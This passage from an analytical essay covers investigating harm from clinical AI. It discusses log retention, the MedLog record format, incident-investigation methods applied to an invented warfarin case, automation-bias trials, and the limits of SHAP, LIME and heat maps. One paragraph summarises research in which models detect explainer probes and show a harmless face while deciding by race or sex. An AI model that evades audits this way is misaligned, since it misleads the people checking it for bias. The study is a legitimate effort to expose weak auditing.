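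Data-protection law also gives organisations a reason to delete records. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK counterpart let them keep personal data only as long as they need it, and a prompt full of clinical notes is very sensitive data. The Omnibus leaves these rules in force. The rules allow an organisation to keep data it needs for a legal claim, so a hospital that knows about an injury can justify stopping deletion. But routine deletion may remove the records before anyone notices the harm.

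Keeping logs for six months would be enough in the warfarin case, where the bleeding began on day four, if someone suspected the assistant. It would often be too short when another doctor finds a missed tumour a year later. Patients in England usually have three years to start an injury claim, often counted from the date they learned of the injury. Hospitals therefore have reason to keep diagnostic tools' logs for longer than the Act's minimum.

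Hospitals also have a legal interest in keeping records. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that a court may more readily infer fault and causation when a hospital had a duty to keep records and kept none. The article also cites the GDPR right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. That right may not help the warfarin patient, because a doctor made the final decision.

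### A flight recorder for clinical AI

Johnston and colleagues suggest that clinical AI may need new duties to log, retain and give access to evidence. Noori and colleagues' proposal, MedLog, is the closest to a flight recorder. Each time a model runs, MedLog creates a record with nine fields: a header with time stamps, the model version, the user, the patient or other subject, the input, internal artifacts such as reasoning text, the output, the outcome and any feedback. The software writes the first part when the model starts, so a record exists even if the run fails. It adds the clinician's response and the patient's outcome later.

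Noori and colleagues tested MedLog in four deployments in Switzerland, Vietnam and the US. These trials are good evidence that hospitals can log AI use at scale, but weaker evidence that the log would work in an injury investigation, since the researchers mainly used it to study performance and usage across many patients.

Storing text and test results would probably be a small part of the cost. BEACON recalculates its scores every five minutes, and in 114 days it generated 223,840 records for 212 patients. If each record took up 100 kilobytes, an illustrative figure, the total would be about 22 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Scans and audio would take up far more space. Hospitals would also have to pay staff to connect the log to each vendor's product, control access and review the contents. The log itself would create a security risk, because a thief could use detailed records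 to copy the model or work out whose data had trained it.

To limit these burdens, MedLog lets a hospital log references to data instead of the data itself. The Bern team stored pointers to cells in the hospital's database. Pointers save space and avoid duplicating sensitive data, but they work as evidence only if the database keeps the old values and survives later migrations. Bern had moved to a new data system in 2024 and had to map its data again.

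MedLog also lets hospitals collect detailed traces only from a sample of cases or when something signals a risk. This could miss the most important cases. If high scores triggered the detailed trace in Bern, the log would have no detailed trace for patients whose risk score had fallen to 0.01 because their laboratory data were old. In the warfarin case, the assistant's advice looked confident and sensible, so it might not have triggered a trace either.

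The standard fields are incomplete here too. The header records when the software retrieved the input, which for the stale INR would be the morning of the advice, but investigators would need the date of the sample. MedLog also lists retrieved documents as optional internal artifacts, so the copied line could be missing unless the logged prompt included it.

A log of this kind would not record whether the doctor looked at another screen or asked a colleague. Some operating theatres have tried recording people as well as machines. *The Next Upgrade for Surgical Procedure-Based Assessments* mentions the "OR Black Box", which captures sound and panoramic video during surgery. On an open ward, such a system would record many patients and conversations unrelated to the AI tool, and hospitals would struggle to get everyone's consent.

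For assistants that recommend drugs or doses, it is better to keep the full text input and output of every request, with the date each test sample was taken, and to restrict who can read them. The files are small, and a hospital can't know in advance which request will matter. When a model recalculates a score every few minutes, it makes more sense to keep only a sample of its internal traces, as long as the hospital keeps the basic record of each run.

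## Reconstructing the care and the clinician's reliance on the output

The secured records can show what the assistant received and displayed, but not how the doctor interpreted the advice or why none of the ward's other checks stopped the wrong dose. Hospitals investigate such questions with methods that predate clinical AI, and most of the steps need adapting rather than replacing.

### Two methods of investigation

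The London Protocol is a method for systems investigations that health services in many countries have used for more than 20 years. It builds on the psychologist James Reason's model of accidents, in which a mistake at the bedside results from conditions that other people created earlier, such as understaffing or a badly designed screen. The new edition, *Systems Analysis of Clinical Incidents* (Vincent, Adams and colleagues, 2024), has eight categories of contributory factor instead of the original seven, because devices, digital applications and AI have changed how clinicians work. It gives little specific guidance on AI, so investigators have to work out for themselves how to apply the protocol.

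England's health service has its own Patient Safety Incident Response Framework. NHS England's *Patient safety incident investigation* (2022) lists the stages of a full investigation: form a team, involve the people affected, agree the terms of reference, gather information, build a narrative, analyse it, develop safety actions and write the report. The method treats people's decisions as consequences of their situation and aims to understand why a decision seemed right to the person who made it.

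The two methods differ on how to treat causes. Vincent and colleagues let investigators rank contributory factors by importance, so that a hospital knows what to fix first. NHS England tells investigators not to rank them and to avoid the word "cause", because readers will take either as assigning blame. Yet it describes a contributory factor as something without which the incident would probably not have happened, which is still a causal test. For AI incidents, a sensible compromise is to rank the technical faults but not the staff's contributions. A hospital has to know whether to repair the interface or clean up the old notes first, and it can learn this without deciding how much of the harm the doctor caused.

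There is little evidence for any of these methods. Vincent, Irving and colleagues (2025) describe the new edition in a journal paper also called *Systems analysis of clinical incidents*. They looked for research to guide the edition and found 20 studies published between 1990 and 2024. Fifteen mostly reported the findings of an incident, with little or no criticism of the method. Only five examined the process of analysis, and none compared methods experimentally. Investigators therefore choose a method largely from experience.

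### What AI adds at each step

A review under the London Protocol needs at least two people: one who knows the clinical setting but had no part in the incident, and one who knows how to investigate. An AI case also needs someone who can read the software's logs and rerun the model. The developer's engineers know the system best, but they have a stake in the result. The protocol bars the managers of interviewed staff from the team, and by the same reasoning the engineers should supply evidence and answer questions but not write the findings.

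The team then decides how far back to look. Vincent and colleagues give the example of a baby born in very poor condition after an emergency caesarean. Reviewers would naturally concentrate on the last hours of labour, but the more important problem might be weak monitoring earlier in the pregnancy. In an AI case, the earlier period includes when the tool was bought, set up locally and last updated. In the warfarin case, it also includes the day someone first wrote "plan: increase warfarin to 5 mg". There is no rule for where to stop, so the team has to weigh the extra time needed against what it might learn.

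The timeline combines records, statements and interviews. NHS England notes that people often work from activity to activity rather than from minute to minute. Software logs are exact to the second, so a timeline built mainly from them will emphasise the 40 seconds of on-screen advice and leave out the relative at the desk or the deteriorating patient in the next bay. Interviews have to fill those gaps. Where accounts differ, NHS England lets the narrative include several perspectives without choosing one as correct. This suits questions about what people noticed or believed, but not the question of which INR was on the screen, which has one answer if the records survive.

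Next, the team identifies what went well and any significant problems in the patient's care, which the protocol calls care management problems. Each problem has to be described specifically, such as "surgeon not informed of patient's latex allergy" rather than "poor communication." "The doctor over-relied on AI" is also too vague, and it assumes a conclusion the team has yet to reach. The team can instead write "the doctor ordered 5 mg while the latest INR was 2.7," a fact that everyone can check.

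The protocol treats defences separately. These are safeguards meant to stop or limit harm, such as a lock on an X-ray room, a second person's check or an alarm. Computerised decision support traditionally counts as a defence, so an AI assistant can be both a safeguard and a source of the hazard. The team should ask whether the other safeguards depended on it. If the pharmacist who reviewed the warfarin order saw the assistant's rationale and the same INR of 1.6, two people checked the order using the same source of information.

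Contributory factors then explain why the problems arose and why the defences failed. Vincent and colleagues ask investigators to go through all eight categories every time, because it is easy to stop at the obvious factor. In an AI case, the obvious factor may be the software, and a team excited or alarmed by the technology could overlook the absence of a pharmacist.

Recommendations are the weakest part of many reports. Reminders, new policies and routine training usually achieve less than fail-safes or designs that make the error impossible. Reminding clinicians to check AI output is therefore a weak measure. A stronger one would be to withhold warfarin advice whenever the latest INR in the input is more than a day old. The hospital would still have to test this rule, since a ward that depends on the assistant may struggle without its advice. The developer may also be the only party able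 to build the rule. The protocol calls for a named owner and a deadline for each action, which for AI may mean negotiating with a company that has hundreds of other customers.

The protocol also warns against reorganising a hospital because of one incident. Larger changes should be based on several similar incidents or on other monitoring. The hospital can still take urgent steps, such as suspending a faulty tool, but it has reason to look for other patients affected by the same fault before changing how the whole hospital prescribes.

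### How much of the model needs explaining

Johnston and colleagues wrote their letter on AI harm partly in response to an article by Macrae, who studies how organisations learn from accidents. Macrae asks how health services will detect that AI played a part in a safety event, and how the parties will share what they know. Macrae also asks who will investigate and explain the event, how they will do so, and how accountability and improvement will be organised afterwards.

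The third question demands the widest range of evidence. Macrae lists six kinds of data, and each could contribute something different to the warfarin investigation:

- Clinical data would include the woman's INR results and the doses she took.
- Experiential data would include what she, her family and the staff noticed.
- Management data would identify who approved the assistant and who received reports of interface errors.
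- Organisational data would include the hospital's warfarin policy.
- Technical data would include the model's version history.
- Regulatory data might reveal whether anyone had tested the assistant with a missing laboratory result.

Macrae also wants investigators to consider the clinician and the software as one system. This is useful because the combination can fail even when each does roughly what people expected. The assistant's designers may have counted on doctors to notice missing results, while the doctor counted on the assistant to fetch them.

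Investigators can't follow everything that happens inside a model but, as Johnston and colleagues point out, they can't fully inspect a clinician's thoughts either. The comparison is a good guide to how much evidence to demand. NHS England warns that people's biases and rationalisations have already shaped what they recall. Investigators still interview them and check what they say against the records. They can treat a model's explanation the same way, as a lead to check. Even complete access to the model might not help much, because a safety team couldn't tell from a list of billions of numbers why the dose was 5 mg.

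If the model version and the input survive, investigators can rerun the model from the same starting point as often as they like. They can't do this with the doctor, who now knows that the patient bled and can't return to that morning's state of mind. But asking the model to explain itself is less useful than asking the doctor, whose account may be distorted but is partly memory. A language model questioned a week later has no memory of the event. If someone gives it the record, it writes a new text about that record.

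Investigators are also better at judging people than software. An experienced doctor can often tell whether a colleague's account makes sense, because both had similar training and make similar mistakes. That instinct is less reliable with software, which can generate a plausible clinical reason for a dose it took from a template. A software fault may also affect many more patients than one doctor's lapse, which usually affects one, because every ward may use the same model and the same broken interface.

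Johnston and colleagues are right to ask for sufficient evidence, but what counts as sufficient depends on what investigators can obtain. An interview may be the best available evidence of a doctor's reasoning. For a model, sufficient evidence should normally include a rerun whenever one is possible, because the model's written reasons are rarely the best available evidence of what drove its output.

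### Establishing reliance in a single case

A clinician relied on an output if it changed what they did. If an assistant recommends 5 mg, a doctor who had already chosen that dose relies on the output much less than one who had planned to continue with 3 mg and switches after seeing it. The signed order would look identical in both cases, so investigators have to combine several imperfect signs of reliance.

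Time on screen is the easiest evidence to measure. Forty seconds is long enough to read a dose and a short reason, but probably too short to open the laboratory results, look up drug interactions and work out a dose independently. The doctor may, however, have studied the chart for five minutes before opening the advice, and the record's audit log can help check this. Comparing the 40 seconds with the same doctor's usual time on warfarin advice would show whether it was unusual.

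A doctor who changed the start date on an order drafted by the AI system but kept the dose must have read at least part of the order. An unedited order proves little, because a doctor who read it carefully and agreed with it would also have left it unchanged.

The rate at which a doctor overrides an assistant doesn't show whether they rely on it too heavily unless we also know how often its advice was wrong. Suppose the doctor had accepted 97 of the assistant's last 100 recommendations. If three were wrong and the doctor rejected those three, they judged every recommendation correctly. If ten were wrong, they accepted at least seven bad recommendations. A pharmacist could review a sample of the recommendations without knowing which ones the doctor had accepted. The investigation could then compare how often the doctor accepted sound and bad advice.

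Workload determines how much checking was realistic. Staff rotas, patient numbers and alert counts help establish what it was, and Vincent and colleagues also recommend spending time on the ward. Asking staff to re-enact a task is useful, but it shows how they do it under calm conditions. Longer observation is needed to see how they manage interruptions. The investigator should also find out what the hospital assumed when it bought the assistant. If managers planned staffing expecting it to save time, the schedule may have left no time for careful checking.

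The protocol's interview begins with the person's role and the order of events as they saw them. It then covers what went well, the care problems and the factors behind each, and ends with how staff handled the aftermath. This usually takes 20 to 30 minutes. In an AI case, it makes sense to hear the doctor's recollection before showing them the logs, which may shape what they remember. Useful questions include what dose they had in mind before they saw the advice, whether they knew of another INR, and how often they had known the assistant to be wrong.

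The interview should also separate trust in the assistant's judgement from trust in its data. *Why digital health fails silently* (Jabin, 2026) describes how digital systems take over tasks such as cross-checking information, which leaves clinicians dependent on assumptions they may be unable to verify. Doctors who had to look up the INR themselves saw its date, but they may not see it if an assistant fetches the result for them. The warfarin doctor could have thought carefully about the rationale, agreed that an INR of 1.6 justified a higher dose, and still prescribed the wrong amount because the result was out of date. Telling this doctor to think more critically about AI would not address that cause.

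Hindsight distorts all of this evidence. NHS England says that nobody who knows the outcome can look back without bias, and it asks investigators to reconstruct the "view from inside the tunnel", the situation as it appeared to the people in it. The 1.6 in the warfarin advice stands out to an investigator who already knows it was stale, but to the doctor it was one ordinary number among many.

A hospital could test how obvious the error was by showing the original screen to other doctors, mixed in with sound recommendations. It would not tell them the outcome, and it would give them about as much time as the original doctor had. If most of them accepted the 5 mg, individual carelessness would be a poor explanation. Volunteers probably check more carefully in a test than on a busy ward, so the result would, if anything, make the error look easier to catch than it was.

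### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. Researchers have measured it by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice.

Dratsch and colleagues found one of the largest effects in an experiment described in the review *Augmentation or erosion*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

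| Experience | When the suggestion was correct | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The AI product was imaginary and its error rate of 12 in 40 was artificial, so the percentages don't carry over to a real clinic. The experiment suggests that an investigator should ask what the tool had produced in the days before the incident, since a run of good advice may have made the doctor less vigilant.

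*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a later experiment using written breast-imaging cases, also found that a higher level of training strongly protected against the bias (odds ratio 0.09). But only 20 residents took part, and the researchers want larger studies to confirm the figure.

Explanations have a mixed record. Image-based explanations gave no significant protection in the JAMA study of 457 clinicians, but written ones could work differently. The study appeared in 2023, before language-model assistants were common in hospitals.

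A 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues suggests that the format of a language model's written explanation affects how radiologists use it. According to the summary *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses and to more appropriate reliance. A list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors are used to, made them more likely to follow incorrect suggestions. Better decisions on average don't prove that the reasoning was faithful, because a doctor may find an error in clearly written steps but can't use them to detect an influence they leave out.

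The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the most relevant trial for the warfarin case. The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025 with 44 doctors, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers gave half of the doctors the original recommendations and gave the other half a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

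Three assessors who didn't know which group a doctor belonged to scored the answers. Doctors with sound advice averaged 84.9% and those with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate what a wrong recommendation can do. Half of the flawed group's cases contained no error. If both groups did equally well on those, the adjusted loss on the other three cases was about 28 points. Using the AI was also optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted it. The doctors had been trained to be sceptical, had plenty of time and could have ignored the advice, advantages that the warfarin doctor probably lacked.

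*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), also a preprint, reports a follow-up trial that tried to reduce the problem. In it, 72 doctors with AI training evaluated six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained serious errors. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green rating for each recommendation, calculated from the scores of three other language models. The second group scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the colour ratings.

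The traffic light might not have helped the warfarin patient much. If the three other models had received the same input, including the INR of 1.6, they might well have rated the advice green. They could have flagged the danger of the antibiotic if it was on the medication list. Checking the advice with another model helps most when the first model reasoned badly and least when both have the same wrong data.

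*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most of the randomised evidence uses written cases. That study came closer to practice by giving doctors spoken AI support while they questioned a simulated patient, and it too found a sign of over-reliance. Experiments like these cannot establish what a particular doctor did in a given case, but their results make it hard to argue that only a careless doctor would have accepted the advice.

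### The clinician as the last safeguard

Toro-Tobon and colleagues use this kind of concern to argue against a common rule in AI governance. US and EU regulators and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output before anyone acts on it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in the BMJ that this makes doctors the final guarantors of systems they can't see into, when patient care already takes all the time and attention they have. They say the rule also moves responsibility for safety away from developers.

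Rejecting an AI tool's advice also takes more work than accepting it and feels riskier, even when the doctor's own judgement is sound. In the thyroid example, a doctor who overrides the tool has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. The doctor may also be liable for the delay if the tool turns out to be right.

The best evidence against this comes from the nudge trial and the radiology study, which both found designs that improved review. Sebin and Karaman Sebin also mention having the software withhold some of its recommendations to limit overreliance. These findings are good reason to think review can be improved, but they are weaker evidence that it can work as a failsafe. A failsafe has to catch nearly every dangerous error, and an improvement of 7.6 points on a diagnostic score is far from that. A hospital should keep human review and improve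 it, but shouldn't count on it to make an unsafe tool safe.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin also cite work saying that meaningful oversight requires the clinician to have the knowledge to judge the output, enough mental space to do it, the authority to decide, and a real opportunity to step in. An investigator can check each of these. The warfarin doctor presumably had the authority to refuse the 5 mg and knew how warfarin works. It is unknown whether they had the time, or any sign that a newer INR existed.

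### Inquiries that stop at human error

The misdiagnosed patient in Fortune's 2025 report shows what happens when nobody asks these questions. An AI-written summary had put false diagnoses into the patient's record, and the public explanation was an isolated human error. There may well have been one, since a person was supposed to check the summary, but that explains only how the mistake got past the check, not why the tool wrote down illnesses the patient didn't have.

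A systems investigation would have gone on to ask whether the reviewer could see the original document beside the summary, how many summaries they had to check in an hour, and whether the screen made it easy to save an uncorrected version. It would also have searched for other patients with invented diagnoses. If the practice treats the event as one person's slip, it is likely to ask that person to be more careful, and the tool may keep producing the same errors for the next reviewer.

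Stopping at human error is an old weakness of healthcare investigations. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* describes "root cause seduction", the temptation to look for a single cause, and notes that analyses commonly identify a human error without asking what lay behind it. Vincent and colleagues attribute the problem partly to organisations having to produce many reports quickly. NHS England adds in a footnote that investigators can usually be most certain about factors close to the incident in time or place, such as individual actions. In an AI case, the click that accepted the advice is recorded with a name and a time, while a faulty update or an untested interface may take months to establish. A team that reports only what it can prove quickly will therefore tend to focus on the clinician's action.

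In AI cases, the error also looks more isolated than it is. Jabin explains that faults in shared digital systems can affect multiple patients before anyone notices, and that staff develop workarounds which hide the fault from managers. Other doctors at the warfarin patient's hospital may have seen the assistant miss an INR result and started looking up results themselves without reporting the problem.

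### The contributory factors in the warfarin case

*From Blame to Learning* lists the eight levels of contributory factors in the new London Protocol. The table applies them to the invented case and separates what is known from what the team still has to find out.

| Level | Known | Still to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Aged 74, with pneumonia, taking warfarin and clarithromycin | Whether she was eating less, which can also raise the INR |
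| Individual staff | The doctor accepted the advice after 40 seconds | What dose the doctor had in mind, and whether they knew of the 2.7 |
| Task | The warfarin dose went from 3 mg to 5 mg | Whether the hospital had a rule for warfarin with interacting antibiotics |
| Team | Nobody reversed the increase before the bleed | Whether a pharmacist reviewed the order, and with what information |
| Work environment | Nothing yet | How many patients the doctor had, and how often others interrupted |
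| Information systems and technology | The 2.7 was missing, and the input contained a nine-day-old 1.6 and a copied plan for 5 mg | Whether the screen gave the date of the INR, and whether anyone received an interface error |
| Organisation, management and culture | The hospital made the assistant available for dosing advice | Who tested it with missing results, and whether staff felt able to report its mistakes |
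| Institutional context | Nothing yet | Whether outside pressure to adopt AI had shortened the testing |

The known entries are mostly about the doctor and the technology, partly because both leave logs. A report written now would probably describe a hurried doctor and a broken interface. Both descriptions may be right, but the empty rows cover factors that nobody has examined yet, and the team shouldn't treat them as irrelevant.

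It may be most useful to find out what happened between the new dose and day four. Warfarin acts slowly, and a patient who has just started clarithromycin needs closer INR monitoring than usual. If nobody ordered another INR until she was in danger, the hospital lacked a check that could have caught the rise, whether the stale result, the copied line or the antibiotic caused it. If staff did measure her INR on day two or three and it was already rising, the team has a different care problem to explain, and the assistant may have had no part in it.

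## Heat maps and feature scores as evidence

Investigators can use interviews and logs to establish how a doctor used an output, but not why the system produced it. For image readers and risk scores, they often also have a heat map or a list of feature scores. Both are attributions, which divide the credit for an output among the parts of the input, such as the pixels of a scan or a patient's test results. Separate software usually calculates the attribution afterwards by probing the model, and that calculation can go wrong even when the model works as designed.

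### Feature scores

A popular method called SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Here the features are the players and the model's prediction is the winnings. The formula, which *Interpretable multimodal machine learning for injury risk stratification in adolescent athletes* applies to sports injuries, gives feature i the score

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

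F is the full set of features, and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out feature i. The term f(S) is the model's prediction from the features in S alone. The software adds feature i to every possible combination of the others, notes how much the prediction changes each time, and takes a weighted average of those changes.

Most models can't run with a feature missing, so the software fills each gap with a value from a baseline, such as an average patient. The choice of baseline can change the answer. For example, suppose an invented risk score adds 2 percentage points for each unit of blood lactate and 1 point for every 10 heartbeats per minute above 60. It adds 6 more points if lactate is above 2 and the heart rate is above 100. A patient with a lactate of 4 and a heart rate of 120 therefore has a risk of 8 + 6 + 6 = 20%.

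With two features, each change in the formula has a weight of one half. If the baseline is a typical ward patient, lactate gets ½ × (10 − 4) + ½ × (20 − 8) = 9 points. The table gives the results for two baselines.

| Baseline patient | Baseline risk | Risk with only the patient's lactate | Risk with only the patient's heart rate | Lactate's score | Heart rate's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward: lactate 1, heart rate 80 | 4% | 10% | 8% | 9 | 7 |
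| Intensive care: lactate 3, heart rate 90 | 9% | 11% | 18% | 2 | 9 |

Lactate ranks first in one list and a distant second in the other, although the patient, the model and the 20% risk are the same. Neither list is wrong; they use different baselines. One shows why this patient's risk is higher than a ward patient's, and the other shows why it is higher than an intensive-care patient's. An investigator who doesn't know the baseline can't tell which comparison a list is based on.

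*Interpretable multimodal machine learning for diagnosis of drug-resistant tuberculosis* describes two high-risk patients whose predicted probabilities were 0.937 and 0.930. SHAP compared these with a baseline of 0.931, so there was almost no difference to explain, and the features got only small scores. A reader of those scores would learn very little about why the model considered these patients high-risk.

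LIME, another common method, makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's data and runs each through the model. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original data, and uses the formula's coefficients as feature scores. The scores describe the model's behaviour only for data similar to that patient's. Because LIME alters the copies at random, a second run can rank the features differently. *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease*, a 2026 review, reports that LIME's rankings varied more between runs than SHAP's.

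Even an accurate feature score describes the model, not the patient's disease. *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data* compares two models of the same type, one trained on data with cancer and non-cancer cases balanced and the other on the original, unbalanced data. When LIME was used to explain their predictions for one patient with lung cancer, age had a coefficient of 0.15 for one model and 0.01 for the other. Both coefficients may accurately describe their own model, but neither measures how much age contributed to the patient's cancer.

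An investigator could easily mistake an explanation of a model's score for evidence about the patient. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (Ibrahim and Hudson, 2026) constructs a case in which a triage system that relies heavily on heart rate gives a low risk rating to a woman with sepsis, whose beta-blocker keeps her heart rate down. A feature list could correctly show that her heart rate lowered the score, and a reader might take this as evidence that she had not looked septic. The developer in this case refuses to disclose how the system weighs its inputs. SHAP and LIME don't need that information, only the ability to run the model many times, so an investigator should at least ask for access to run it.

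### Heat maps

The simplest heat maps use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM makes a similar calculation late in the network, where the image has become a coarse grid, so it highlights broad regions instead of single pixels. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline image, often a black one, to the real scan. The result depends on the choice of baseline.

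A heat map can show an investigator which part of an image influenced the model's output, but not which feature in that area the model responded to. If the map highlights the lower left lung, the model may have responded to fluid, the edge of a rib or a wire lying across the chest.

### Tests that damaged trust

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether heat maps depend on what a model has learned. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and recalculated the maps. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which produce sharper pictures, did not change even when the network had lost everything it had learned. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. A sharp heat map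 of a lung may therefore show little more than the lung's outlines.

The networks in that study classified everyday objects, handwritten digits and clothing. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depended on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the test. The method's failure in 2018 therefore doesn't prove that it fails on every medical model. The safest course is to run the test on the model involved in the incident, which requires access to its weights.

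A model can also be built to hide its bias from SHAP and LIME. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decided purely by race or sex, yet the explanations from both methods looked innocuous. SHAP and LIME test a model on altered copies of a record, and these copies often don't resemble real records. A detector recognised the copies and sent them to a harmless second model, while real people still got the biased decision.

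Few developers of clinical AI are likely to do this deliberately. But the experiment also shows a problem with explaining models built in good faith, because SHAP and LIME may test them on combinations of values that no real patient has. An investigator may learn little from those tests about how the model behaves on the ward.

The best-known test of heat maps in medicine is *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2022). It compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists at locating ten kinds of finding, and the radiologists outperformed all seven overall. The gap was largest for findings that were small, complex in shape or present in several places. The underlying model was excellent at detecting devices such as tubes and pacemakers, but the hottest point of its Grad-CAM map fell on the device only 36% of the time.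 Ridley reported in *Solving the 'black box'* that the team concluded heat maps were "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions."

This result is easy to over-read, because a heat map can correctly show what a model relied on without locating the disease. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) gives a thought experiment in which every X-ray with a fracture has an "R" marker in the corner, every X-ray without one has an "L", and a network relies only on the letters. A faithful heat map would highlight the letter and score zero for locating fractures, while a method that highlighted random bones would score higher. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model or the heat-map method caused the poor results.

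Explanation methods also disagree about the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they had often encountered such disagreements. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

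Medical studies from 2026 report results ranging from near-total disagreement to close agreement between feature-scoring methods. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* compared rankings from SHAP, LIME and a third method, and found that the highest correlation between any two was 0.11, where 1 means identical rankings. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, SHAP and LIME shared between one and four of their top five features, depending on the model and the stage of disease. In *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, the two methods agreed on the top three features. Agreement is mildly reassuring, but both methods test the model on altered data and could be wrong for the same reason.

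### Whether newer methods do better

Heat maps in some recent studies match doctors' markings well. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the tumour in 91% of 912 images. In *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, a later version called Grad-CAM++ came closest of four methods to pathologists' outlines on 2,847 images. These figures aren't comparable with the chest X-ray results, since the images and diseases differ. Agreement with doctors also doesn't establish that a heat map faithfully shows what the model relied on.

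For *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps from a chest X-ray model and gave them an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. In 9% of the maps, however, they saw signs that the model was responding to artefacts in the image. All 100 maps came from cases the model had classified correctly, whereas an investigator usually has to explain a wrong answer.

Researchers can test a heat map's faithfulness by erasing the highlighted areas and measuring how far the model's confidence falls. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 124 medical imaging studies from 2019 to 2024, recommends this test but found little standard evaluation. *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification* reports such a test on 20 eye images. The maps did best for glaucoma and worst for cataract, but with only five images per category, the difference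 could be due to chance.

MedicalPatchNet, a recent design by Wienholt and colleagues, builds the heat map into the model. It cuts a chest X-ray into 64 squares, scores each one separately and averages the scores. The heat map displays those scores, so a square can't influence the result without appearing on the map. On the chest X-ray benchmark from the 2022 study, the map's hottest point fell on the finding 48.5% of the time, compared with 37.6% for Grad-CAM and 81.4% for a radiologist. However, when the researchers looked only at findings the models had correctly detected, Grad-CAM++ matched the radiologists' outlines better than MedicalPatchNet did.

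Newer methods can locate disease better in some settings. There is much less evidence that they explain an ordinary model more faithfully, because few studies test this and some of those are very small.

### Whether to explain models or build simpler ones

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods are unlikely to support decisions about individual patients. Ghassemi does see a use for explanations in helping people audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of a talk she gave. An incident investigation falls between these two uses because it concerns one patient but looks for a flaw that may affect others. An attribution from one case can be a reasonable ground for suspecting a flaw in the model,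 but by Ghassemi's argument it can't show that the model's advice for that patient was justified.

According to Wienholt and colleagues, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further and argues that explanations added afterwards are unreliable and misleading, and that developers should build models people can understand directly. The invented lactate score is a model of this kind. An investigator could work out the 20% by hand, without SHAP or a baseline.

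The usual objection to simpler models is that they are less accurate, and patients may be better off with an opaque system that makes fewer mistakes. Ibrahim and Hudson accept that this has force but argue that the riskier the use, the more important it is to be able to explain a failure. MedicalPatchNet scored 0.907 across ten findings, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the conventional network scored 0.908, but MedicalPatchNet did noticeably worse on pneumonia. It also can't combine clues from distant parts of an image, such as an enlarged heart and changes in both lungs. The researchers tried two other interpretable designs on the same X-rays, and neither produced a reliable classifier. Even MedicalPatchNet shows only which squares of the image mattered, because the network that scores each square is still opaque.

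Rudin's argument is strong for risk scores with a modest number of inputs, where a hospital can reasonably ask a developer to prove that an opaque model is worth the loss of clarity. It is harder to apply to scans. In both cases it can guide a hospital that is buying a system, but it can't help an investigator who has to examine the model that was running when the decision was made.

### Shortcuts and input faults

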